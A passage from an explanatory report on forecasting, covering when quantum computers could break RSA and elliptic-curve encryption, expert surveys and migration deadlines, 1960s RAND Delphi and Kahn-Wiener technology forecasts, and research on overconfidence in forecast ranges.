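| Superconducting grid, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Superconducting with longer connections, 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Neutral atoms, 2026 | 67,000 to 102,000 | |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | 23,000 | 3.1 days |

The last three rows do not continue the trend of the first two, because their machines are smaller but harder to build in other ways. *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026), which also promotes a security product, cites an assessment that the cat-qubit figure requires about 100 years between bit-flips. The best peer-reviewed measurement with full quantum control is 22 seconds.

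Nasir and Ahmad make the opposite adjustment, replacing the 0.1% error rate assumed for planning with rates measured on chips, whose median is about 0.4%. The median number of qubits required rises 4.6-fold, and the 90% range spans a factor of forty. If the number of qubits doubles every 18 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top takes eight years. Error rates will probably improve before anyone builds a machine this large, so the higher median may be too pessimistic. The width of the range is still informative because the usual estimates are single numbers.

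The forecast date also depends on which type of encryption is chosen as the milestone. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits could take only minutes to break the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys used by Bitcoin. Many websites and messaging services rely on similar keys, so a forecast for RSA-2048 may give their users too late a date.

AI has also begun to lower the requirement. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a factoring circuit, redesigned using language models, that needs fewer than 1 billion Toffoli gates, compared with Gidney's 6.5 billion. Heffernan reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed one component of the elliptic-curve attack with one-seventeenth as many gates as the smallest earlier design, but 12% more qubits. Faster AI progress could therefore bring this milestone forward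 as well.

Forecasters may find it harder to follow such improvements in future. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits so that attackers couldn't use them, and published a cryptographic proof that lets others check the size of the circuits without seeing them. They argue that researchers should keep publishing the sizes of their circuits, but a government or criminal group would have no reason to.

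### What the experts expect

Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed quantum computing experts every year since 2019 for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. They ask how likely someone is to build a machine that can factor a 2,048-bit RSA key within 24 hours. The newest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, reports a 28% to 49% chance within 10 years and a 51% to 70% chance within 15.

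Respondents choose a band of probabilities, such as 30% to 70%, and the two figures in each range are the averages of the bottoms and the tops of the chosen bands. The ranges are therefore not margins of error, and opinions vary much more than they suggest. Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, reports that 7 of the 26 experts put the 10-year chance at 5% or less, while 6 put it above 70%.

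| Edition | Respondents | Average chance within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 37 | Up to 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19% to 34% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28% to 49% |

(The number for 2023 comes from the Global Risk Institute's *2023 Quantum Threat Timeline Report*. The 2024 figures and the 31% are from Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*.)

The upper figure rose by 15 points in the latest edition, but the experts may not have changed their minds by that much. The 10-year window ends a year later in each edition, which adds about 4 points even if nobody's view changes. The panel also lost six members. If all six had given 5% or less, losing them and moving the window would together have raised the average from 34% to about 46%. This is an extreme case, so some of the rise probably reflects a real change of view. Experts cited Gidney's 2025 estimate among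 their reasons, though they answered before the new estimates of 2026.

The survey's estimates have changed less over a longer period. Ivezic notes that the 2019 to 2021 editions gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than the latest one does. The experts' confidence in that date has therefore fallen slightly since 2019, even though the estimated number of qubits needed fell twentyfold. The experts may have expected better algorithms from the start, or slower hardware progress may have offset the gain, but the survey averages can't show which.

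The survey has other weaknesses. None of the respondents is based in China, although they consider it the most likely challenger to North America. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ, the company where Mosca and Piani work, sells products that protect against quantum attacks. Ivezic, who also sells advice on the subject, argues for tracking engineering progress directly instead of averaging opinions. That would respond faster to new results, but turning the measurements into a date still requires forecasting how fast they will improve.

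### Mosca's inequality

Mosca's best-known contribution is a rule for deciding when to replace vulnerable encryption. An organisation is already late if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until the machine exists

The rule counts the years of secrecy because an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 10 years, replacing its systems takes 7 years, and the machine arrives in 12. Records the hospital sends just before it finishes the replacement must stay private until year 17 (7 + 10), but an attacker could read them from year 12. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have to finish within 2 years.

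Since nobody knows when the machine will arrive, the useful quantity is the chance that it arrives within the total number of years on the left-hand side. According to the experts' latest average estimates, an organisation with a total of 10 years has a 28% to 49% chance of being late, and one with 15 years has a 51% to 70% chance. An organisation with a total of 30 years should start now even if it trusts Sevilla and Riedel's original median of 2050. The choice of forecast matters mostly for organisations with shorter totals.

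### Deadlines without an agreed date

Governments have set migration deadlines even though, as the Global Risk Institute acknowledges, experts generally don't know when a quantum computer able to break encryption will exist. The Canadian and European dates below come from Ivezic, the Australian one from ScienceAlert, and the British ones from ITPro's *Google just revised its 'Q-Day' timeline*. The American dates, which were in draft form in 2024, come from Gidney.

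| Authority | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| European Commission | Start in 2026; critical infrastructure by the end of 2030 |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 2030 |
| Canadian government | Department plans by April 2026; high-priority systems by the end of 2031 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Migration activities by 2031; all systems by 2035 |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Discourage vulnerable methods after 2030; disallow them after 2035 |

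Gidney does not expect a quantum computer large enough to break encryption by 2030, but he supports the American deadlines because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow." Such a deadline reflects how much risk an authority will accept and how long it takes to replace vulnerable encryption, so it can be sensible even if the machine probably arrives later.

Readers can easily mistake such a deadline for a forecast. ITPro reported in March 2026 that Google had warned quantum computers could break current encryption as soon as 2029. But the Google statement it quotes describes "an ambitious timeline" meant to speed up migration. The press had made a similar mistake with the year in *AI 2027*.

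Lynn (2026) reports in *What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?* that large technology companies urged faster migration to new encryption in December, after AI companies told the US government about new findings on current cryptographic systems. Membrey (2026), commenting on the same events in *AI and encryption*, advises switching now but not relying on the new encryption alone.

The 2035 deadlines are too late for some data under Mosca's rule. A message sent under the old encryption in 2035 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if no quantum computer can break that encryption before 2045. In the latest survey, 92% of the experts put the chance of such a computer within 20 years at 50% or more, and nearly half put it above 99%. Data that must stay secret for a long time therefore needs to move to new encryption first, as the earlier deadlines for high-priority systems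 would require. In research by the consultancy Bain, cited by ITPro, 71% of organisations expected quantum attacks within five years, but only one in ten had a plan for dealing with them.

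## Technology forecasts of the 1960s that have come due

People who forecast AGI or code-breaking quantum computers may wait decades to learn how well they did. Panels in the 1960s made similar forecasts for the years up to 2000, which can now be checked. Gordon and Helmer ran one such exercise at RAND and described it in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They complained of a "near-vacuum" of tested techniques for looking ten to fifty years ahead. But governments made plans that far ahead anyway, so Gordon and Helmer thought it better to collect experts' intuitions systematically than to rely on casual guesses.

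### The Delphi method

The Delphi method uses questionnaires instead of a meeting, where a persuasive speaker can sway the group and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have defended in public. Experts answer separately, the organisers circulate a summary without names, and the experts answer again.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 took part, including 35 members of RAND's staff and the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with 14 or 15 people replying on average. The science panel's rounds went as follows:

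1. Members named inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items.
2. Members spread their probability for each item over several periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out when each person's probability reached 50%, then took the median of those years and the range containing the middle half of them.
3. The organisers announced a consensus on ten items and invited objections. They asked again about 17 others, and anyone whose date fell well outside the majority's had to give a reason.
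4. They circulated the minority's reasons alongside the majority's view and asked once more about the items still in dispute.

The published ranges show how much the members' median dates differed, not how unsure each member was. Gordon and Helmer measured individual uncertainty separately, by asking for the year by which people felt 90% confident that a development would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave it even odds.

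### How the dates turned out

| Forecast | Median date and middle half | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global satellite communications | 1968 (1967 to 1970) | 1969 |
| Fusion power | 1986 (1980 to 2000) | Not by 2026 |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 (1987 to 2000) | Not by 2026 |
| Making rocket propellant on the Moon | 1990 (1980 to 2020) | Not by 2026 |
| Machine that reads IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (1984 to 2000) | 2020s at the earliest |
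| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 (1990 to 2010) | First clear success in 2000 |
| Commercial transport by ballistic rocket | 2000 (1985 to never) | Not by 2026 |

The forecasts for satellites and gene therapy were excellent. The others were all too early, most of them by decades. For a median of 1986, 22 years ahead, the usual ratio gives a 90% date of about 2004, and for a median of 1990 it gives about 2011. Fusion, weather control, lunar propellant and the IQ machine all missed those dates. If the panels had been well calibrated, only about one item in ten would have missed its 90% date. But these items aren't a fair sample of the whole study. They are the ones whose dates Gordon and Helmer printed in the text, often because the item might matter for weapons or because the panel disagreed about it.

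The automation panel also got the order of events wrong. It expected robots that collect refuse and do household chores to come first, then a machine that could pass the IQ test, and then newspapers printed at home from a remote source. Newspapers reached home computers in the 1990s, machines that could read an IQ test came in the 2020s, and general household robots are still uncommon.

The same panel predicted that office automation would displace a quarter of the workforce sometime between 1974 and 1979. Almost all its members considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals. One respondent objected that there was "no relation between level of technology and level of employment". American employment grew by about a quarter during the 1970s.

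The population forecast is easier to judge because it can be compared with a simple extrapolation of past growth. The panel's median for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, which implies growth of about 1.4% a year. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, or roughly 1.8% a year. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that the panel's whole middle range lay below the extrapolation. The experts expected growth to slow, mainly because of the spread of birth control, but they expected it too soon. Experts who later forecast energy costs also did worse than simple trends.

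### Knowledge or conformity

The panels' dates moved closer together as the rounds went on. On a typical repeated question, the final range was five-eighths as wide as the original one. The members may have learned from one another's reasons, or they may simply have moved towards the majority. The questions also changed, as these three examples show:

| Question | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
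| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting hereditary defects | 1993 (1982 to 2033) | 2000 (1989 to 2015) | 2000 (1990 to 2010) |
| Widespread use of personality-changing drugs | 2050 (1984 to 2050) | 2000 (1980 to 2033) | 1983 (1980 to 2000) |
| Machine intelligence | Upper end "never" | 1995 (1985 to 2025) | 1990 (1984 to 2000) |

The second-round question on machine intelligence was about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth. The organisers replaced this with the IQ test in the third round, and in the fourth they explained what it meant for a machine to "comprehend" a question. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from asking about a narrower and easier milestone.

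Between the last two rounds, the range for that milestone shrank from 40 years to 16. Machines that could read such a test arrived near the far end of the wider range and more than twenty years after the end of the narrower one. The panel also converged on gene therapy, and its final median was right. A minority had argued that doctors would have to treat the embryo, which they couldn't reach. The majority kept its date, and the patients successfully treated in 2000 were infants, not embryos.

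Neither two examples nor the study's design can show whether the feedback improved the forecasts. Nearly half of the science panel's members answered only one of the four questionnaires, so later rounds partly recorded different people's opinions. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of new wording, feedback and changes in membership.

The procedure also gave people a reason to conform. In the third round, members had to write an explanation in the comments column only if their date wasn't close to the majority's. Gordon and Helmer accepted that anonymous feedback still exerts a mild social pressure, and regretted that they hadn't pressed dissenters harder for their reasons or let the others criticise those reasons. An organiser could measure the pressure by asking two groups to answer again, after showing the others' dates to only one of them.

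*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, which looks back on the RAND studies, proposes judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. By that standard, wording the questions more clearly was an improvement, because confusion about a question is avoidable. But if panel members merely drifted towards the median, the narrower range of forecasts hid genuine uncertainty.

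### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds judge the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each judge rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters were thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

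About 45% of the forecasts passed. The pass rate was about 80% in computing and communications and below 50% in every other field. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were in computing and communications: cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

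How bad 45% is depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They said they would back roughly 90% to 95% of the list, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser found a better clue in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the first hundred were all more likely than anything in that range, each had a probability above 83%, and at least 83 of them should have come true.

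Bad luck can hardly explain the difference. If the hundred outcomes were independent, each with an 83% chance, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of about 4, and the result would be ten standard deviations below the expected 83. The outcomes probably weren't independent, since a general slowdown would have hurt many of them. A correlation of 0.1 between every pair would raise the standard deviation to about 12, but the result would still be three standard deviations too low.

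The 45% is open to some doubt. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although much of the book reads as if they were. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, and they disagreed most about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". One of the five ratings was "not yet", so some of the failures may only have been late, though they still count as failures because the list was about what would happen by 2000.

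Albright recommends looking for sustained trends in the underlying technologies, where falling costs let more people experiment and so keep the trend going. This fits computing well, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. Spaceflight was also advancing impressively in 1967, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have expected people on Mars before 2000. Albright's point about falling costs is more useful, because computers were becoming cheap enough for many buyers, while space programmes depended on a few governments.

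### Dates that depended on money

The RAND study's space panel gave very narrow ranges for events in the following 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to firm official timetables. Their summary of the forecasts included a permanent Moon base and crewed flybys of Mars and Venus by 1984. But NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s, and after the Moon landings the United States didn't fund the base or the flybys. So the missed dates are weak evidence about how well the panel understood rockets.

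Gordon and Helmer handled this problem better when forecasting weapons. They asked the panel for one date if development continued as it was and another if a government began a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait. When members then had to give a single date, which meant also guessing whether a crash programme would happen, their typical range became noticeably wider.

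Planners of fusion power did something similar. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with five levels of funding, each leading to a different date for a demonstration power plant:

| Funding | Demonstration plant |
| --- | --- |
| Highest | 1990 |
| Second highest | 1993 |
| Middle | 1998 |
| Second lowest | 2005 |
| Lowest | Perhaps never |

From the 1980s, actual fusion funding was far below the levels for which the plan projected a date. People who joke that fusion is always thirty years away usually ignore the funding condition and treat the early dates as failed forecasts. But the plan isn't evidence that the fusion researchers were right, because the money was never spent and nobody knows whether it would have produced a power plant by 1990. The planners also had an interest in making generous funding look productive. A conditional forecast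 is more informative than a single date, but it can't be scored if its condition is never met.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed such records for Open Philanthropy to learn how far he could trust forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that he could learn little from the records. He also commissioned a new study of old long-range forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from too.

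Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964, which matches an item in Gordon and Helmer's study, was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet met this description within that period if thousands of users count as wide access, but the forecast was decades too early if wide access requires billions.

Forecasts from the 1960s usually lacked probabilities, so nobody can check the forecasters' calibration. Later scorers can also leave out probabilities that were given. Muehlhauser's examples include a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts "will be in use between 1972 and 1988". Those years are the middle half of the RAND panel's dates. About half of the experts had given a date outside that range, so marking the statement simply right or wrong treats it as a firm prediction that the panel didn't make.

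Even a precise forecast with a probability needs a baseline, because forecasters can score well by predicting only easy things. Nobody polled other experts on Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations in 1967, so we can't tell whether their colleagues would have done better or worse than 45%. Most of the old forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, since they had no plan to check the results.

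People remember old forecasts selectively. Most arguments Muehlhauser had seen about long-range forecasting were anecdotal, with optimists listing prescient forecasts and pessimists listing embarrassing ones. Gordon and Helmer's study was also selective, because they dropped some questions that seemed less important and on which the experts disagreed widely. Their published list therefore overstates how much the panels agreed.

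The best-designed studies mostly covered shorter periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on world politics for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when he published his main results in 2005, most of the "long-term" forecasts he could score had looked only three to five years ahead. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues reported that over periods of up to 25 years, specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders.

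Japan has the longest series of technology forecasts made with the Delphi method. Its government has surveyed thousands of specialists about every five years since the early 1970s. In later official reviews, roughly two-thirds of the topics in the first survey had come about at least partly, but far fewer had fully. The reviews also counted technologies that arrived later than the experts had expected, which makes the record look better than a test of the dates would.

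Together with Albright's 45%, this supports only a rough base rate. Perhaps half of the specific technologies that experts expect within a few decades arrive in that time, with a higher share in computing and communications. That rate would be good calibration for median dates like those of the RAND panels, which were supposed to have even odds, but it was a serious failure for innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called "very likely".

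## How the cases compare, and where overconfidence comes from

Anyone making a blended forecast has to decide what to combine, how much weight to give each part, and how correlated the parts' errors might be. The table shows these decisions for the best documented cases, alongside what has happened since.

| Case | What was combined | Who set the weights | Shared error | Width of the result | Events so far |
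| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Six estimates of the computation needed | Cotra | All six used growth rates held at single values | 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052, 80% by 2100 | Effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of 3.6x |
| *AI 2027* forecast, April 2025 | Two models with many common inputs | Each forecaster, informally | Lifland chose a later date than either model gave | Lifland: 2026 to after 2050 (80%) | Corrections moved both models more than a year later |
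| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Three methods within one larger model | Each forecaster | Kokotajlo narrowed his range because the methods agreed; the others allowed for unknown errors | 3 years (Kokotajlo) to 43 years (Lifland) (80%) | AI apparently sped up research sooner than the model expected |
| Epoch AI's review, 2023 | Five models and, separately, five sets of judgements | Eight staff members | Epoch kept the two groups apart | By 2100: 54% from the models, 88% from the judgements | Milestones not reached |
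| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 1,714 researchers' answers about every task | Equal weights | Not addressed | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 | The next survey's median was 2042 |
| Solar panel costs | One model, with errors from 53 technologies | None needed | Range widened to match past errors | $0.04 to $0.56 per watt in 2030 (80%) | Ranges fitted past prices; solar electricity stopped getting cheaper in 2025 |
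| Quantum hardware, 2020 | Trends in qubit numbers and error rates | An error-correction formula | Requirement held at a single value | Mid-2039 to mid-2058 (90%) | Estimated requirement fell from 20 million qubits to under 1 million |
| RAND's Delphi panels, 1964 | Experts' dates over four rounds | Equal weights (the median) | Anonymous answers, but feedback encouraged conformity | Fusion: 1980 to 2000 (middle half of experts) | Satellites and gene therapy on time; most others in the text decades late |

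Measured errors set the width of the range only in the solar case. In the other cases, people chose the width, either directly or through the inputs and models they used.

### How a blend becomes too narrow

An input fixed at a single value adds no uncertainty to the forecast, however little the forecaster knows about it. Cotra fixed her growth rates this way in the biological anchors forecast, and her largest error was in one of them. Astral Codex Ten adds that a few smaller errors happened to be in the same direction, which increased the total error.

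Giving each input a range helps only if the ranges are wide enough. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) discusses a $3 million study of nuclear power safety that assumed 5% and 95% limits for failure rates at each level of its analysis. If people set such limits too close together at several levels, the errors compound.

Suppose a model adds up five equally uncertain inputs with bell-shaped errors, and the forecaster gives each one a range half as wide as it should be. If the errors are independent, the range for the total is also half the right width, and a stated 80% interval contains the truth only 48% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 that the model ignores, the range for the total is about a third of the right width and contains the truth 33% of the time. Making the model more detailed by adding inputs doesn't correct this.

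Models that share a growth trend also go wrong together, as the two *AI 2027* models did when the same corrections pushed both forecasts later. The trend can itself depend on people's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which chip makers used as a baseline for their plans and Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI companies similarly build data centres because they expect progress to continue. If investors lost confidence, every model that extrapolates computing power could fail at once.

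A forecaster who already has a date in mind can reproduce it unintentionally. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this risk when it published its August 2026 inputs. A forecaster can also bias the date by rechecking inputs only when the result looks odd, which catches errors that move the date away from the expected one but misses errors that move it closer. After a few rounds, several methods may agree mainly because the forecaster stopped looking for mistakes in each one once its result looked right.

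People then read the agreement as independent confirmation. In their review, Sarma and colleagues do this when they argue that the move to earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation. They call these methods independent, but survey respondents and market forecasters can read the models, and all of them see the same new AI products. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. The common shift is good evidence that AI improved faster than people expected, but weaker evidence that the new dates are right.

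Finally, weights can only divide probability among existing models, and the true outcome may lie outside all of them, as it did with the solar cost projections. Models that predict a later arrival can also be missing. Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that investment and progress in AI will continue. They think a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash could plausibly cause a long stagnation, but they don't develop that scenario.

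### Experiments on overprecision

Psychologists use the term "overprecision" for being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. They measure it by asking people to give ranges for quantities such as the length of the Nile and counting how often the ranges contain the true value.

In 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students to estimate ranges for a set of quantities. One group gave a low and a high value for each quantity, with a 1% chance that the truth was below the low value and a 1% chance that it was above the high one. The truth should have fallen outside these 98% intervals 2% of the time, but it did so 46% of the time. Another group gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, and the truth still fell outside their ranges 38% of the time.

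The first five rows below come from the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues. The others come from *Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy), *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey), and *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*.

| People | Stated chance | How often the range contained the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business students | 98% | 54% |
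| Business students asked for more extreme limits | 99.8% | 60% |
| Business students before and after one round of training | 98% | 61%, then 77% |
| People given extensive historical data | 98% | 58% |
| Weather forecasters, on the next day's high temperature | 75% | 73% and 79% in two studies |
| Participants in several later experiments | 90% | Less than 50% |
| Executives, on stock market returns | 80% | 36% |
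| Participants using different estimation strategies | 90% | 30% to 35% |

The people with historical data could have done much better by using it mechanically. For 11 of their 14 questions, the range from the lowest to the highest past value contained the correct answer. The other three quantities had steadily risen or fallen, and simply extending the trend would have come close. Lichtenstein and colleagues conclude that the participants must have given too much weight to their own mistaken knowledge.

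One strategy in the *Fermian guesstimation* experiment was to break a question into parts, estimate each part and combine the estimates, much as an intuitive model does. This barely changed how often the participants' ranges contained the true answer. The result suggests that building a detailed model may not correct a forecaster's ranges either, although the participants were answering general questions without a simulation to help them.

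People seem to be overconfident partly because they produce a range that feels reasonable and pay little attention to the stated probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes software developers who gave equally wide ranges for how long tasks would take, whether researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* summarises research in which people were badly overconfident about ranges they had produced themselves but well calibrated when they evaluated ranges supplied by others.

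The way a question is asked affects how overconfident people's answers are. In one experiment in Lichtenstein and colleagues' review, the truth fell outside people's 98% intervals 34% of the time when they gave the low and high values themselves, but only 5% of the time when they gave the probability that a quantity exceeded a specified value. Haran later developed another way of asking that reduced overprecision and sometimes removed it.

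These experiments are a reason to prefer the AI Impacts survey answers given as probabilities to those given as years when judging how uncertain researchers are. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates, but the experiments don't show whether those dates are more accurate.

Experience at forecasting doesn't guarantee wide enough ranges either. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made in a survey since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, despite regular feedback. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that forecasters in the same survey judged their errors realistically over short periods but not over periods longer than a year. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives' ranges were worst when the market was most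 uncertain.

It is hard to know how far to widen a range to correct for overconfidence. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) explains that someone who knows that people's ranges are too narrow may already have widened their own, and may then widen it too much. The post suggests writing down a reasonable range without thinking about its probability, then multiplying its width by 1.5 to get a 50% range. This assumes that the first range would contain the truth a third of the time, as the 50% ranges given by Alpert and Raiffa's students did. For positive quantities, the post recommends widening the range on a logarithmic scale.

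The choice of correction makes a large difference to Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder. His 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, or from 5 to 44 months ahead. Widening it by a factor of 1.5 on a logarithmic scale moves the end to late 2032. Widening it by a factor of about 2.7, as the executives' 80% intervals needed, moves the end to early 2051. Kokotajlo isn't a business student or an executive, and he may already have allowed for overprecision. The experiments give a strong reason to suspect that ranges based on judgement are too narrow, but they don't show how much to widen this one.

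### Too late, too early and too wide

Overprecision doesn't make a forecast too early or too late. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024) reports that economic forecasters showed little optimistic bias but were far too confident.

Large errors in technology forecasting have gone in both directions. Cotra's growth rates and the solar projections implied too little progress. In an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, which Sarma and colleagues describe, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The actual scores fell "in the far right tail" of the forecast distributions. RAND's panels, Kahn and Wiener's list and the first version of the *AI 2027* model erred towards dates that were too early. Making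 every date later "to be cautious" would therefore make sense only if forecasts usually erred in that direction, which the record doesn't show.

A blended forecast can also be too wide, and always is when its component forecasts differ but are each well calibrated. Even economic forecasters are not always overconfident. Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* reports that they overestimated their errors when forecasting less than three months ahead, although their errors two to four quarters ahead were two to four times as large as they had estimated.

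Overly wide forecast ranges have drawbacks. Friedman (2025) discusses the view that national security officials tend to be underconfident because their professional culture discourages analytical risks. If so, leaders may miss feasible opportunities. Friedman says it is notoriously difficult to tell whether underconfidence or overconfidence is the larger problem, because one outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. A general who gives a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses may still have judged the odds correctly.

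A very wide range can also let readers believe whatever they prefer. Ord suspects that many ministers who hear that AI might arrive early or late will pick a date that suits them. In Forethought, he compares them with a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because no eruption is also a credible outcome.

### Which remedies work

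Putting a distribution on every input has worked for technology costs, where Farmer and Lafond could estimate the uncertainty from past prices. The *AI 2027* forecasters had to set most of their ranges by judgment, and they gave no range for one influential input, the rate at which doubling times shrank. Distributions based on judgment are better than single values, but the experiments suggest that many will be too narrow.

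Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs the date depends on. The critic titotal used it effectively on the *AI 2027* model. Cotra had done something similar informally, discussing which parameters were most important and letting readers change them, but her headline forecast remained too narrow. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal analysis might have identified the growth rates as crucial if she had given them distributions. There is thus good evidence that sensitivity analysis can find weak points, but it improves a forecast only if the values tested are far enough apart and the forecaster then changes the headline distribution.

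Reserving weight for models that nobody has listed is sensible in principle, but these cases provide little evidence about how much to reserve or where to put it. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" protected her only against a late arrival, whereas her largest error made the forecast too late. Lifland's allowance for unknown errors apparently helped him in 2025 but hurt him in 2026. In a simpler case, a reader of *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* reports that he estimated the parts of his work projects that he could identify, then increased the total to cover what he had missed. His projects almost always came in on or under budget, but a buffer that nearly always suffices may be too large. He also had many finished projects to learn from.

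Setting the inputs before seeing the results should make it harder to steer a model towards a familiar date. The AI Futures Project mostly did this in August 2026, and METR's November measurement was still unexpected under its model. Hiding the results can't correct a faulty model or stop someone from choosing inputs that feel consistent with a date, so the unexpected measurement doesn't count against the practice. None of the cases compares forecasts made with and without seeing the results, so the reasons for the practice are its logic and the little effort it takes.

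Independent teams have a better record when they make different mistakes. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that a crowd's forecasts were overconfident, while an ensemble of models from many teams was better calibrated. Having several teams did not help the solar projections, however, because many of their models shared assumptions. For AI, Sarma and colleagues find few independent models or modellers. They recommend funding rival models with different structures and bringing in people such as econometricians and historians of technology. Hiring another team to run the same kind of model would help less.

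Scoring forecasts of near-term indicators has the most direct supporting evidence. Alpert and Raiffa's students improved after one round of feedback. In another experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, four sessions with extensive feedback cut the share of true values falling outside participants' 98% intervals from 39% to 12%. In Steinhardt's experiment, machine learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, although superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

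Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, gave some people feedback on their own performance and others feedback about the subject. The first group became less overconfident. The second got better at distinguishing likely answers from unlikely ones, but also became more overconfident. A forecaster who reads every new AI result without scoring their past forecasts may therefore become more overconfident even as they learn more about AI.

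Scoring can reveal intervals that are too wide as well as too narrow. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for 20 benchmark scores, revenues and other quantities. If the intervals are well calibrated and the outcomes independent, the chance that 10 or fewer intervals contain the outcome is only about 1 in 400, and the chance that all 20 do is about 1 in 90. Either result would be a clear warning that the intervals are the wrong width. But outcomes in the same year partly depend on the same pace of AI progress. If the hits and misses have a correlation of 0.3, the 20 forecasts provide only about as much information as three independent ones.

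Even regular feedback may not be enough to prevent overconfidence, as the economic forecasters described in the Irish Times show. Scoring forecasts can reveal a mistake about the pace of progress within a year or two, as it did for the AI Futures Model, but it doesn't test estimates of how much progress a milestone requires.

### Choosing a plan without one forecast

A planner can also stop trying to agree on a single distribution. Robust decision making, the approach that Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommended in 2003, starts from the available plans and looks for one that does acceptably well whichever forecast is right. It works roughly as follows:

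1. List the possible plans, the uncertain conditions they might face and the results that matter.
2. Estimate how each plan would do under many combinations of those conditions, without first deciding how likely each combination is.
3. Find the conditions under which a promising plan fails.
4. Change the plan to reduce those failures, often by adding early steps and rules for later adjustment, and test it again.

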